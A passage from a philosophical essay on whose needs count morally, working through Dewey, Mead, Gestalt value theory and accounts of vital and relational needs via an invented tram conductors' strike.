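Zink also assumed that a moral theory should first say what is good, and then define the right as whatever promotes it. By 1932 Dewey distinguished the right from the good. In a passage that Zink quotes, Dewey wrote that other people's demands, considered as claims and expectations, make up the right. These demands eventually broaden a person's idea of the good, until the person feels that nothing is good for them unless it is also good for others. The conductor might at first regard the passengers' complaints as a nuisance, but gradually come to think that a good settlement would also get them home.

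This is a plausible account of how people learn to care about one another, but it is less successful as a justification. Some conductors will listen to complaints for years without broadening their idea of the good. Dewey can say they failed to respond to a claim that deserved a response, but then he has to explain why it deserved one.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Dewey's ethics, Elizabeth Anderson interprets him in a way that avoids Zink's circle. In her reading, people discover what is good by reflecting on their own desires, and what is right by encountering the socially authorised demands of others. Praise and blame are a third source of evidence, and no source automatically overrides the others. Fesmire's essay in the collection by Frega and Levine traces this part of the 1932 *Ethics* to Dewey's 1930 article "Three Independent Factors in Morals". If the right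 has its own source, Dewey does not have to prove that the good is social before saying that the conductor owes the passengers something.

But this reading gives up Zink's hope that social well-being would define the good in a way that let people work out what is right. Anderson says Dewey could not define the right as whatever promotes the good of society, because any conception of that good has to persuade each person that it gives their own claims a reasonable place, and so already includes a notion of right. That seems correct, and it means nobody can first describe social well-being in morally neutral terms and then use the description to decide whose needs count. The dispute is now over which claims are reasonable. The conductor will deny that a stranger's wish for a tram on Tuesday gives the stranger a claim on anyone, and the passengers will disagree.

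According to Anderson, Dewey applies his experimental method to these disputes too, treating principles of right as hypotheses that new regrets, complaints and disapproval can count against. People need not accept unreasonable complaints, but they can also test the judgement that a complaint is unreasonable. This is good advice for a transport board that wants to be fair to everybody, but the agent in Zink's objection will accept neither the passengers' dissatisfaction nor their complaints as evidence.

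The reading does better at giving ordinary people a reason to respect the right. They want cooperation from other people and protection against their encroachments. They also value relationships that could not exist without claims on both sides, and those claims draw some of their authority from the love, respect and loyalty people feel within them. A conductor who values the company of workmates already has such a reason to take their claims seriously. The reason is much weaker when the claim comes from a stranger riding only two stops.

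Dewey's view also allows the conductor to object to the passengers' demands. Mathias Girel, in *Duties and the Ethical Space of Claims in Dewey’s 1932 Ethics*, examines whether the 1932 treatment of duty contains new arguments, and why Dewey never used William James's account of obligation, which he had once called "the simplest and best". Frega and Levine report that Girel stresses the link Dewey saw between the sense of duty and the state of society, which implies that some social conditions put the justification of moral claims in doubt. If cheap fares depend on starvation wages, the conductor can object that the passengers have no standing to demand service on those terms. This claim is self-regarding, but only an equal one, because anyone in the conductor's position could make it.

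### Mead's rule

George Herbert Mead, Dewey's friend and former colleague, put the requirement more simply. In *Fragments on Ethics*, published after his death in *Mind, Self and Society*, he wrote that people should act "with reference to all of the interests that are involved". He was willing to call this a categorical imperative, Immanuel Kant's term for a command that binds people whatever they want. Kant's own test asks whether one could will that everybody act in the same way. Mead thought this test could be used to expose people who make exceptions of themselves, such as a thief who wants to keep stolen goods as property, but could not be used to decide what to do when old standards had broken down and people had to work out new ones.

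Part of Mead's argument has the gap that Zink found in Dewey's. Mead reasoned that because human nature is essentially social, moral ends must be social too. But he also compared moral thinking to science. Scientists must consider all the facts that bear on their problem, and only those. A biologist who studies whether organisms inherit acquired characteristics can ignore the theory of relativity. Likewise, people with a moral problem must impartially consider the interests that conflict in it, but they need not survey everything that anyone has ever valued.

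This rule handles the problem of circularity better than Dewey's standard does. People can list the interests a strike involves by finding out whom it affects and how, without first deciding which interests are legitimate, so the list is not circular. The conductor and the union organiser could draw up the same list while disagreeing about the strike. The rule's moral assumption lies in the instruction to consider everyone on the list impartially, where it is at least easy to see.

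Mead's comparison with science gives the agent little reason to follow that instruction. A chemist who overlooks a relevant fact is liable to make a false prediction, and the failed experiment will reveal the fact. But a conductor can disregard the passengers' losses and still make accurate predictions.

Mead offered another reason. He thought that people who recognise interests counter to their own replace a narrow self with a larger one that can identify with the interests of others, so they do not really sacrifice themselves. This may well describe a conductor who joins the strike reluctantly and ends up devoted to the union. But others will strike and lose their $10 without feeling any such change, and a contented egoist can reject Mead's reason as easily as Dewey's claim that generous interests develop the self.

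Someone who accepts the rule still has to decide how much each interest matters. Mead said that people should deal with these interests rationally, and he denied that ethics could lay down in advance what to do. So if a conductor says "I need my wage", Mead would put the wage on the list of interests to consider, along with the other conductors' $30 and the passengers' dollar, but would give it no extra weight for being the conductor's own. Dewey's standard, which demands a fair distribution, gives much the same answer. Neither answer settles whether to strike. If the conductor asks why strangers' interests should be on the list, Dewey and Mead can appeal to the people who made the conductor's life possible and to those the conductor already cares about, but very few of the 5,000 passengers are in either group.

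## Demands that seem to come from the situation itself

A tram conductor who sees an old man waiting at a stop in the rain may feel a pull to get him home, and only later wonder whether strangers count. The Gestalt psychologists built a theory of value on experiences like this. Their school began in Germany around 1910 with Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler, who held that people perceive organised wholes, such as melodies, rather than assembling them from separate sensations. Dewey thought that a situation needs whatever would resolve the trouble in it. Wertheimer and Köhler added that people can experience such a need directly, much as they hear that a tune is unfinished.

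### What Köhler meant by requiredness

Köhler (1938), in *An Analysis of Requiredness*, used "requiredness" for the way one part of an experienced whole calls for another part or rules it out. Suppose a pianist plays some chords that establish a key, then stops on the leading note, just below the home note. Listeners hear the sequence as incomplete. The home chord would sound right and other chords more or less wrong, but after a different opening the same chord might sound wrong. A suit likewise calls for some colours of tie and clashes with others, although several ties may suit it equally well. According to Köhler's later summary, quoted in Martinelli (2015), *Wolfgang Köhler on facts and values*, requiredness exists only within a context, depends on the things that fit or fail to fit there, points from one part of the context to another, and makes a demand that can be more or less intense.

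Köhler was arguing against the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who held that a thing acquires value when somebody takes an interest in it. Köhler agreed that this sometimes happens. Hot meat looks delicious to someone who has skied for hours in the frost, but repulsive after too large a meal. But he thought Perry had not examined what an interest is like. Köhler described an interest as an acceptance or rejection directed from the self to an object, both of which are parts of a person's experience. He called anything with this kind of direction a vector, and this definition does not require a vector to start from the self.

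Köhler thought that many vectors start outside the self. When a policeman holds up a hand, a driver feels the demand to stop as coming from the policeman. A beggar's outstretched hand is hard to resist in the same way. Köhler also described wanting to go on reading a fascinating article while feeling growing pressure from a piece of work due before the next month. He concluded that the demands people experience as their own are only a special case, and asked who had given the self "a monopoly for demands".

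### How much of the egoist's claim this refutes

Zink's agent says that the only "real, valid" needs are the agent's own. If "real" means that people experience no demands except their own, Köhler has refuted the claim, at least about most people. A conductor who hesitates at the depot gate while the strikers watch feels a demand that comes from them.

The agent might answer that the conductor has projected a private feeling onto the strikers. Köhler replied that the history of a demand does not determine where people experience it now, just as soap he bought in Boston would still be in America if he found that it had been made in France. This is a good reply about experience, but a demand's origin can still matter when deciding how much weight to give it. If the strikers' stares trouble the conductor only because of a childhood fear of disapproval, he may reasonably give them less weight.

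The agent might also say that people help beggars only to relieve their own discomfort. Köhler considered a similar suggestion about a reader who finds a logical mistake in a book and crosses it out in annoyance. The reader does want to correct the mistake, but the argument would be just as wrong if the reader felt nothing. Köhler thought that theorists tend to confuse these two demands, one in the argument and one in the reader. The comparison with the beggar is imperfect, because logicians can show that an argument is invalid without mentioning feelings. The agent will ask for a similar demonstration that the beggar's need matters.

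We can't tell whose needs a demand serves from where it seems to come from. An author may experience overdue work as a demand from outside, even if finishing it would benefit only the author. Love for a friend comes from the self, but acting on it may benefit only the friend. An egoist can therefore accept Köhler's whole description of experience and still hold that a demand is valid only if meeting it benefits the egoist.

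Köhler did not claim to have ruled this out. By calling a value objective, he meant that people find it in the object rather than in themselves, and he warned that this does not make it valid for everyone. One of his examples was a belligerent reactionary who experiences badness as a fact about socialists, just as a lover experiences charm as a fact about the beloved.

### Wertheimer's bread and brick

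Köhler referred readers to Wertheimer's essay "Some Problems in the Theory of Ethics" (1935) on the question of which demands are valid. Wertheimer described a situation as a structure with a gap that some things fill and others do not. In his example, a child is hungry, and a man building a small house is one brick short. Someone with a piece of bread and a brick gives the brick to the child and the bread to the builder. Anyone can see that this is the wrong way round without needing a theory of the good.

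The example is not circular, because hunger and a missing brick are plain facts, and people who disagree about morality can agree on which gift fills which gap. But it works partly because the giver needs neither the bread nor the brick. If the giver is hungry too, the bread fills either person's gap equally well, and the structure of the situation does not determine who should eat. The existence of a gap also does not show that anyone ought to fill it, since an arsonist who lacks only a match has a gap that no one should fill.

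Wertheimer's view of the self suggests how he might have answered the hungry giver. Stemberger, in *Ego and Self in Gestalt Theory*, quotes a 1924 lecture in which Wertheimer said that the ego is only one part of what a person experiences, and stands out against other egos only under special conditions. He thought it would be "the most unnatural behavior" for people who are together, as at work, to act as separate egos. Children at play do not normally do so. A giver who saw the situation this way would see two hungry people and one piece of bread, and might break it in half. That would respect the equal claim, that the agent's needs count as much as anyone else's, but rule out any stronger self-regarding claim.

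It would be a good result, but Wertheimer has to show that what is "unnatural" is also "wrong". A strike is one of the special conditions under which people who usually work together discover that their interests differ. Some people also hardly ever see things as Wertheimer describes. Stemberger, a psychotherapist, writes of people who treat others as extensions of themselves, and to whom everything around them seems arranged to serve their immediate interests. Such a person may feel very few demands from anyone else. Wertheimer could call this abnormal, but he would need a further argument to show that it is a mistake about whose needs count.

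### Mandelbaum and the fitting response

Maurice Mandelbaum, an American philosopher who taught at the same college as Köhler, developed these ideas into an account of moral obligation in *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955). *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?* (McGrath 2025) quotes his description of a "reflexive demand", which people feel as coming from outside and directed against them. Someone who sees a child fall into a pond when nobody else is near feels this kind of demand. *Maurice Mandelbaum as a Gestalt Philosopher* (Verstegen 2000) notes that Mandelbaum preferred the word "fitting" to "required". Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review of the book quotes his thesis that every moral judgement rests on seeing whether a person's response fits the demands of the situation. In the pond example, the fitting response is to wade in rather than walk on to catch a tram.

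Mandelbaum separated "direct" moral judgements from "removed" ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* connects this distinction with the one between first-person and third-person points of view. The bystander at the pond judges directly, while somebody who reads about the rescue in a newspaper makes a removed judgement. Mandelbaum thought that theories based on good results seem plausible mainly to people outside a situation, because those who face a demand do not find themselves calculating. The conductor at the gate sees a few dozen workmates, but a newspaper reader may think of 100 conductors and 5,000 passengers. It is not obvious which of them can better judge whose needs count.

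In *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong objects that describing moral obligations as felt demands to do what fits either leaves out some obligations or is too broad to capture anything distinctive of morality. Köhler's account is broad, since it covers neckties and chords as well as beggars. The conductor may feel that the uniform calls for polished boots, but nobody would call that a moral requirement. If the agent in Zink's objection treats the strikers' demand the same way, as felt but not binding, describing the feeling accurately will not show that the agent is wrong to do so.

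### When the self's demand is stronger

Suppose the conductor feels both the strikers' demand and the need for the wage, but the latter more strongly. Since requiredness comes in degrees, one could say that the most intense demand should win. Self-regarding claims would then win whenever people feel their own needs most strongly, as they often do. This rule would also favour whoever is nearby. The conductor feels a vivid demand from the old man at the stop, but none from most of the other passengers, whom the conductor never sees.

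Köhler did not propose this rule. He wrote that one requiredness is often the enemy of another, and admitted that his analysis gave no basis for settling such conflicts. He did suggest looking at the conflict itself, as a situation with its own requiredness. The conductor might notice, for example, that it does not seem right to collect the $30 after the strikers have each given up $10 to win it. Many people would feel this, and a theory of fairness should explain such responses. But another conductor might look at the same conflict and feel just as clearly that family comes first.

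What seems fitting also depends on how much of the situation a person considers. In *Gestalt Justice*, the economist Ekkehart Schlicht (2001) imagines a workforce whose pay is unjustly low. Paying one worker fairly corrects an injustice if we consider only that worker, but creates another if we compare that worker with the rest. Similarly, a strike may look fitting to someone who thinks of the conductors and unfitting to someone who thinks of the whole city. Schlicht proposes judging the rules at one level by those at the next level up, such as a rule of equality. But equality among conductors and equality among everyone who uses the trams are different standards, and people must choose between them before they can tell what fits.

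### Can blindness be explained without a moral standard?

When two people perceive different demands, a Gestalt psychologist can say that one of them has missed something. Köhler pointed out that tone-deaf people cannot hear what a sequence of chords requires, and that this does not make the requirement unreal. Verstegen compares Köhler's and Wertheimer's view with that of the philosophers Max Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann, who attributed some failures to act rightly to "moral blindness". Verstegen objects that the term explains nothing, which seems fair unless there is an independent way to tell who is blind.

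Karl Duncker, another Gestalt psychologist, argued in 1939 that people who disagree morally about an act usually give it different meanings, according to Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*. In biblical times, people generally borrowed money out of desperate need, and charging interest exploited that need. Under capitalism, borrowers often use loans to make a profit, and interest gives the lender a share. Duncker concluded that lending at interest had become a different act, not that people had changed their minds about the same one.

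The conductor and the union organiser may disagree in this way. The organiser sees working through the strike as taking a benefit that others have made sacrifices for, while the conductor sees it as feeding the children. Mandelbaum listed several similar sources of disagreement. People may see an act or a situation from different perspectives, expect different results, or consider a narrower range of results than others do. A. R.'s *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience*, another review of Mandelbaum's book, lists "the primacy of facts" among Mandelbaum's principles for validating moral judgements. If the conductor wrongly believes that the strike has no chance, correcting the mistake may change what seems fitting.

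The explanation is less convincing when the facts are agreed. Ragsdale asked people to interpret values they had ranked, and found that a person who ranked equality first meant something very different by it from a person who ranked it last. This supports Duncker, but it may also show that people adjust their interpretations to suit their rankings. And if Duncker's followers treat every lasting disagreement as proof of a hidden difference in meaning, no disagreement could count against their view. An egoist could also accept that the disagreement comes from a difference in meaning, and say that to him the passengers' losses mean only some noise at the tram stop.

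Tone-deafness is easier to establish. We can ask people which of two notes is higher, and their answers do not depend on any view about how a piece of music ought to end. We could test the conductor in a similar way by asking how badly the strike will affect the passengers, or whether the old man at the stop is in distress. Some selfish people would fail. Ragsdale suggests that strong fear or desire narrows people's view of others until they see them as mere obstacles, and a conductor terrified of eviction might not notice that the old man is ill. "Blind" then has a plain psychological meaning, and the conductor can discover the mistake by looking again when calmer.

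But a skilful swindler would pass the test, because swindlers have to know what other people need and fear. If someone perceives all this and still feels no demand to help, calling them "blind" can only mean that they fail to respond as they should. The argument is then circular again, because we would need to know which demands deserve a response before we could tell who was blind to them. The egoist can equally say that the organiser is blind to the conductor's right to put self-interest first. Köhler noticed that people in political arguments constantly think each other blind or stubborn, because each seems to see the value in the thing itself. McGrath discusses a possible explanation, Gilbert Harman's view that people who hold a moral outlook can literally perceive acts as right or wrong in the light of it. If Harman is right, the conductor and the organiser may each see the situation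 in the light of their own morality.

A conductor who says "I need my wage" may be describing the sort of experience that interested Köhler, since a person can feel as much pressure from unpaid rent as from a beggar's outstretched hand. Köhler and Mandelbaum could accept this as one demand among several and ask the conductor to look properly at the strikers and at the old man in the rain. Many conductors would then feel that other people's needs mattered too. But if the conductor looks, describes everyone's needs correctly and still feels only the pressure of the rent, Köhler and Mandelbaum can point to nothing more in the situation.

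## Needs fixed by serious harm or by social roles

Köhler and Mandelbaum could ask the conductor to look at the strikers again, but they had nothing to add if a careful look changed nothing. Philosophers who write about needs usually start instead by asking what happens to people who go without something. They hope the answer will show which needs matter, regardless of what anyone feels.

Brian Barry, who held that a need is only as important as the end it serves, did not expect this to work. In 1965 he granted that in core cases everyone can tell that the end is something like health. But he insisted that need is "still derivative" even there, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. On his view, a conductor who says "I need my wage" still has to say what the wage is needed for.

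David Wiggins replies that "need" also has a categorical sense. This is easiest to accept in cases like the encyclopedia's example of a baby who needs its diaper changed, because no one who knows what babies and diapers are would ask what the change is for.

Guy Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "need" has two senses. He compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination", and argues that "needs" works like "must" in both. It means that something is necessary by some standard set by the context, which might be her health or the election rules. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, partly defends Wiggins by pointing to the noun "need". An evil king can say "Tom needs to be executed", but it would be odd to say that Tom has a need to be executed. When we say that people have a need, we normally mean something that is good for them.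 But a union organiser who tells the conductor "You need to strike" may mean only that the strike will fail otherwise.

The dispute between Barry and Wiggins makes little difference to the agent in Zink's objection. If needs matter because meeting them prevents harm, Barry can name preventing harm as the end, and hardly anyone will ask why that is important. But both philosophers still have to tell the agent whose harm counts.

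### What makes a need vital

Harry Frankfurt sorted needs by their relation to desire. People have a free volitional need for something if they need it only to satisfy a desire they could give up, as a conductor might need $10 for the next instalment on a gramophone. If they cannot get rid of the desire, as with an addiction, the need is constrained volitional. A non-volitional need does not depend on desire. For example, a sick person needs medicine even if they would rather not take it. Frankfurt thought free volitional needs lack the special moral force of the other two kinds, because people who go without what they need suffer harm only if the need is outside their control.

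This rules out the gramophone without any judgement about the strike, since whether someone could give up a desire is a question for psychology. But it also gives some moral force to the needs of a compulsive gambler. In *Needs and Moral Necessity*, Soran Reader (2007) doubts that an addict's need for heroin makes a moral demand on anyone, although a dying cancer patient's need for the same drug does. One of her reasons is that the addict's need may result from choices the addict is responsible for. That may be right, but anyone who applies this condition has to decide what people are responsible for, and the conductor and the union organiser may disagree about that too.

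Wiggins compared needs by several measures. Badness is how grave the harm of going without would be, and urgency is how soon someone has to act to prevent it. A need is entrenched if circumstances or human nature leave little room to change it, and substitutable if something else would do instead. He called a need vital if going without would be bad, the need is entrenched, and it has almost no substitutes. Urgency is not part of this definition, so a need can be vital long before anyone has to act.

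By these measures, the conductor hardly ever has a vital need for the wage itself. Money is highly substitutable, and $10 from a brother or a strike fund buys as much medicine as $10 from the tram company. The conductor vitally needs the medicine. Reader reports that Wiggins made a similar point about transport. He thought that, strictly speaking, people need access to the places they often have to use. On this view, a passenger who can easily walk to work does not need the tram.

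Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, sets out Wiggins's definition of needing something in terms of possible futures. Simplified a little, it works like this:

1. Take all the futures that could realistically follow from the present circumstances.
2. Choose some later time, and set aside the futures in which the person is suffering harm at that time.
3. If at least one future remains, and the person has the thing in every future that remains, the person needs it.

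Suppose the conductor will become homeless unless the landlord receives $10 by Friday. If a friend lends the money in even one realistic future, the conductor could keep the room without the wage and so, by this definition, does not need it. Colton thinks the definition misses too many needs. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt could survive the night with warm clothes, a large fire or a dune buggy. Since any one of them would be enough, the definition implies that the person needs none of them in particular. Colton proposes asking instead whether the person's life would be worse, in the relevant way, without the thing than with it. By that test, the conductor needs the wage if no friend would lend the money, even if one could.

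Another of Colton's objections applies to strikes. Someone with a painful dental appointment tomorrow can avoid harm tomorrow only by skipping it, so Wiggins's definition implies that this person needs to skip it. Similarly, a conductor who joins a successful strike is $10 short this week but $30 better off later, and it would be strange to say that every such conductor needs to stay out of the strike. We have to weigh the harm against what comes before and after it. But the later $30 does little to help a conductor who is evicted before it arrives.

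Moral judgements can enter the definition through the choice of futures. Wiggins left out futures that violate certain social norms, so on his account people need money for shoes partly because stealing them is unacceptable. The conductor and the organiser both accept the norm against theft, but they disagree about other norms. No conductor can need to work if the organiser leaves out every future in which somebody breaks a strike, but many will need to work if the conductor leaves out every future in which a parent accepts charity.

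"Harm" causes a similar difficulty. Some philosophers count needs as important only if meeting them prevents serious harm. Fletcher warns that they must not define "serious" by what we have moral reasons to prevent, because that would be circular. They could instead define a serious harm as one that threatens a person's life or ability to make choices, which a doctor can often recognise, but this seems too strict. Fletcher imagines Felipe, who is flourishing until he falls ill. Without a transplant he will survive and still make his own decisions, but he will be in pain for long periods and have to give up some of his projects. Most people would say he needs the transplant.

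Colton thinks ordinary speakers draw the line much higher, at a life that is going well. If friends are only getting by, we ask what they need, and we stop asking once they are doing well. The choice of line matters for the conductor, who could be getting by on the present wage and still have many needs in Colton's sense.

### Lists drawn from social life

Other philosophers ask what people must have to take part in society. In 1987 David Braybrooke chose four roles (citizen, parent, householder and worker) and counted something as a basic need if people could not carry out these roles without it. He drew up his list by considering what would give someone a genuine choice of taking up each role and by looking for common elements in existing lists. The list was a life-supporting environment, food, water, rest, whatever else keeps the body intact, companionship, education, social acceptance,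 sexual activity, recreation, and freedom from harassment.

Braybrooke called these course-of-life needs, because people typically have them at some point whatever their plans. He contrasted them with adventitious needs, which people have only because they have taken up a particular project. The conductor might object that recreation is on the list and a gramophone provides it. Philosophers usually answer that recreation is the need and a gramophone is only one way of satisfying it. Some people satisfy it by walking in the mountains.

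Whether people can hold down a job without sleep is a matter of fact, but the choice of the four roles is partly a value judgement. Braybrooke looked to what people typically do, yet people also typically worship, make friends and fight wars. Someone who includes the parent and leaves out the soldier has presumably thought about which parts of life deserve support. That judgement is general and doesn't decide the strike in advance. The conductor and the organiser could both accept the four roles and go on arguing, because each can use the list to support their side. Without a wage, the conductor may fail as a parent and householder. A conductor who works through the strike may lose the other workers' acceptance and face harassment at the depot.

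Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried in 1991 to identify needs without choosing among social roles. They asked what people must have to participate, without impairment, in any form of life. They answered that people need physical health and autonomy, meaning the mental competence to deliberate and choose. They then used social science to list what health and autonomy depend on. The list includes clean water and nutritious food, which people need to stay healthy, along with housing, a safe workplace, security in childhood, close relationships, economic security, education and safe birth control. Researchers can measure how far people have each of these.

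This argument assumes very little about morality. A monk, a soldier and a pickpocket all have to stay reasonably healthy and think clearly, so we need not decide which of them lives well. But Kate Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, observes that theories of universal needs that stick to abstract goals offend few cultural relativists but give policy-makers little help, while more specific theories can be accused of cultural bias. Everyone can agree that the conductors need health. An organiser who says that they need economic security has a better argument for a strike, but has to persuade people that the present wage does not provide it.

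David Miller followed Wiggins in defining needs by harm, but held that people suffer harm if they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society. He divided needs into basic ones, such as food, which people must have to live decently anywhere, and societal ones, which depend on the society. Literacy is a societal need in any technologically advanced society. To find out what people in a given city need, we have to know its norms.

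"Decent" here might mean whatever the people of the city regard as decent. An investigator could discover this by asking them, without making any moral judgement, but if they think a damp cellar is decent enough for tram conductors, then on this definition the conductors need nothing better. "Decent" might instead mean what really is decent. In that case the people of the city can be wrong, but saying so requires a moral judgement. That judgement concerns a standard of living, and people who disagree about the strike could still agree that a family without shoes falls below it. The definition becomes circular only if decency also covers conduct, so that the organiser can say that nobody lives decently on a strike-breaker's pay.

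### A vital need of one's own

All these accounts exclude some claims the conductor might make. Wanting something badly does not make it a need, and an outsider can rank a sick child's medicine above a gramophone without taking sides in the strike. But a conductor who is about to become homeless meets every account's test for a need, and so would the agent in Zink's objection if the agent were gravely ill. That agent could then say that only the agent's own vital needs count.

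The agent cannot plausibly deny that other people have vital needs. If going without water for a week would kill the agent, it would kill a passenger too. But Shaw points out that a need does not give anybody a moral reason without a further premise. A houseplant needs water, yet an owner who lets it wither does not wrong it. The premise is that there is some moral reason to protect the welfare of those who have moral status, as people do and plants perhaps do not. Conductors and passengers are all people, so anyone who accepts this premise must reject the exclusive claim. But the agent can accept every fact about thirst and still reject the premise.

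Reader and Brock (2004), in *Needs, Moral Demands and Moral Theory*, argued that philosophers cannot satisfactorily replace the concept of need with value, duty, virtue or care, and that a theory based on needs may have to replace existing moral theories. Fletcher objects with a dilemma about what "Hillary needs water" means. Suppose first that it means morality requires Hillary to have water. Her need then cannot justify the requirement, because it is the same thing as the requirement. It would also seem to follow that someone who is unconscious from thirst, with nobody near enough to help, does not need water, which is clearly false. Suppose instead that it means Hillary will suffer harm without water. This is much more plausible, but then we could talk about harm instead of need.

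Fletcher's argument implies that a follower of Dewey who replaces "the needs of the situation" with "the vital needs in the situation" has adopted a theory about harm. Needs remain important, since few things matter more than harm. But the agent can adapt to this too, by saying that only harm to the agent counts.

Even people who care about others may not think that a vital need is always enough to justify help. Barry imagined someone reasoning that Hitler will die without an injection, and so must not have one. Reader is inclined to agree that wicked people weaken their needs' claim on others. But if so, we must judge how people have behaved before we can tell how much their needs count. An organiser who thinks strike-breaking is wicked will then give less weight to a strike-breaker's need to pay rent, and we cannot tell from the definition of a vital need whether the organiser is right.

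### Needs within relationships

Reader restricts the scope of needs in another way. She holds that a need creates a demand only within a moral relationship. Outside one, the demand is only potential, just as a question that nobody has asked you does not oblige you to answer. A relationship requires a real connection, something that goes on between the two parties. Her examples include kinship, physical presence, a shared history or project, membership of an institution, conversation and trade. Having something in common is not enough. Two strangers who have both had heart transplants have no relationship until they meet, and a fan who knows everything about a film star has no relationship with the star.

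On this view, the conductor has strong ties to the other conductors, with whom he shares a depot, a union and perhaps years of work. Selling someone a ticket probably creates a relationship too, because trade is on Reader's list, but it is a slight one, and she thinks slight relationships bring fewer demands. Most of the 5,000 passengers travel on other trams. Their needs make no actual demand on this conductor unless working for the company that carries them counts as an indirect encounter.

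Reader's restriction still rules out the exclusive claim, because everyone is born into relationships, and she thinks people cannot cancel some of them. A father who arranges never to see his son is still his father. But the restriction allows a group version of the claim, in which the needs of conductors matter to conductors and the needs of strangers do not. Ralph Waldo Emerson took this attitude when someone told him of his obligation to the poor and he asked, "Are they my poor?" Reader accepts that others may owe little to people who have few relationships through no fault of their own.

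A possible compromise is that threats of death or serious injury create obligations even between strangers, while lesser needs, such as the need for moral support, create them only between people who are already connected. All the conductors would then have some obligation to a passenger who will die unless they reach a hospital, but not to one who will be late for a concert. Kimberley Brownlee thinks even this is too narrow, because lonely people need company and may have nobody with a special responsibility to provide it.

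The agent will ask why relationships create obligations at all. Reader answers by describing ordinary moral practice, in which people take themselves to have obligations to those they are connected with. She even says that to take yourself to be in a relationship is to take yourself to have the obligations and entitlements that go with it. But someone who feels no obligation to his workmates can agree that he has shared a depot with them for ten years and still deny that this creates a relationship in Reader's sense. If Reader replies that it does, she needs a separate argument for the obligation.

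Taken strictly, Reader's definition rules out self-regarding moral claims, because it says a moral relationship holds between a moral agent and something else, and nobody is something else to themselves. The conductor's need for a home therefore places moral demands on his family and workmates, but not on him. A conductor who says "Morality requires me to work, because I need the wage" would be wrong, though the union might still have to help. Reader does not apply the definition so strictly. She thinks, for instance, that people can themselves need to keep their promises, because breaking them harms the person who made them, and that this need can help make a promise binding. But the strict version has the advantage of treating the conductor's need as a serious claim on other people without letting him turn it into a duty to himself.

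### How people respond to each other's needs

Experiments can at least show how many people respond to a need that is not their own. *Evidence on Need-sensitive Giving Behavior* (Traub, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2021), from a German research group on need-based justice, reports a dictator game with 492 students. In each pair, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous recipient, who has no say. Beforehand, the students reported their income, any state support and their travelling time to the laboratory. They also stated what payment, from €0 to €16 on top of a fixed €5, would be appropriate for their personal situation. Most planned to spend their earnings on food or meals in the university cafeteria.

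The dictators could make their gift depend on how much the recipient had asked for. Of the 246 dictators, 139 (57%) gave more in response to greater need, at least when the requests were low. Another 17% gave nothing, 17% gave the same whatever the request, and 7% gave less to those who asked for more. Dictators were more generous when the recipient's income supported the request. But telling them about the recipient's circumstances did not raise the average gift above that in the standard game.

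Most of these students therefore treated another student's need as relevant to what they should do with their own money. The 17% who gave nothing behaved as Zink's agent would, although some of them may simply have thought that a fellow student could pay for lunch. We cannot tell from the experiment whether students exaggerated their needs in their requests, but the dictators' response to the income figures makes sense if they suspected that some did.

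The Experimental Philosophy Blog summarises related studies in which participants judged other people's needs impartially. They treated survival needs as the most important, followed by decency, belonging and autonomy. This fits Miller's emphasis on decency better than it fits Doyal and Gough, who made autonomy one of two basic needs, though participants may not have understood "autonomy" as the mental competence to choose. Participants were also less willing to compensate people who were accountable for needing more, which agrees with what Reader says about the addict.

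Agreement of this kind is easier to reach when the judge has nothing to lose. In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs*, for example, Bauer and Romann asked 400 people in Germany to divide a good between two imaginary people who had contributed equally but needed different amounts, for different reasons. The conductor is in the position of one of the imaginary people. Bernhard Kittel, who works on such experiments, told scilog, the magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, that researchers debate intensely how well laboratory results transfer to real life. He thinks the results are still useful for showing how robust a social mechanism is.

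### Whom should the union excuse?

The union could use Wiggins's measures to decide which conductors to excuse. In the invented figures, the strike succeeds if 80 of the 100 conductors join it, so the union can let 20 go on working and still win $30 for everybody. Suppose that four conductors ask to be excused:

- One has a child who will become dangerously ill without medicine this week, and nobody will lend the $10 to buy it.
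- One will fall behind with the rent, but the landlord will wait a month.
- One has gambled away the rent and faces eviction on Friday.
- One owes an instalment on a gramophone.

The parent comes first, since the harm is serious and imminent and nothing else will cure the child. The tenant with a patient landlord has a serious need, but it is not yet urgent, and the $30 may arrive in time. The request for the gramophone comes last. The gambler is harder to rank. If only the severity and urgency of the harm count, the gambler's claim is stronger than the other tenant's. Many participants in the German studies would probably have ranked it lower, and Reader might too. But a union that does so is judging the gambler's past as well as the gambler's need.

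If 30 conductors have vital needs, the union cannot excuse them all without losing the strike. But strike pay can buy the food, medicine or room they need as well as wages can. The union could excuse 20 of them and pay the other ten $10 each. The $100 would come to about $1.43 from each of the 70 conductors with no vital need at stake, and each of them would still be more than $18 better off if the strike succeeded.

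The union will probably want evidence, as a court does when it applies a statutory test of need. Reader gives a reason to be careful in collecting it. She says that public toilets for disabled people in England are often locked, so people who need them must identify themselves and ask for a key. People also need dignity, and a conductor who has to show the family's accounts to the whole depot may prefer to go hungry.

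The union should also let conductors turn the exemption down. James Griffin described a group of scholars who would rather extend their library than buy exercise equipment, although only the exercise is a need. He thought it would be odd to insist on giving them what they valued less. Similarly, a conductor with a weak chest might care more about the strike than about affording a warm room, and is entitled to make that choice.

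The passengers hardly figure in this ranking, because most people have no vital need for the dollar they lose. Reader holds that benefits people do not need make no moral demands, so on her view 5,000 lost dollars do not add up to a reason against the strike. Richard Arneson rejects such thresholds and thinks that enough bites of chocolate could morally outweigh a premature death. Reader finds this shocking, but her own view is also hard to accept when neither side has vital needs at stake, since 5,000 annoyed passengers surely matter somewhat. If some passengers have to get to hospital, their needs rank equally with the sick child's, and the union could ask the 20 conductors who are working to run the hospital line first.

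A conductor who says "I need my wage" has a good claim to be excused if losing it would mean losing a home, but a poor one if it would mean losing a gramophone. A conductor who cares only about the gramophone can understand this ranking and still see no reason to be bound by it. A conductor whose child depends on the wage has the strongest claim. Morality may even require that conductor to work, though the vital need behind the requirement is the child's.

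## What a society needs: David Copp's theory

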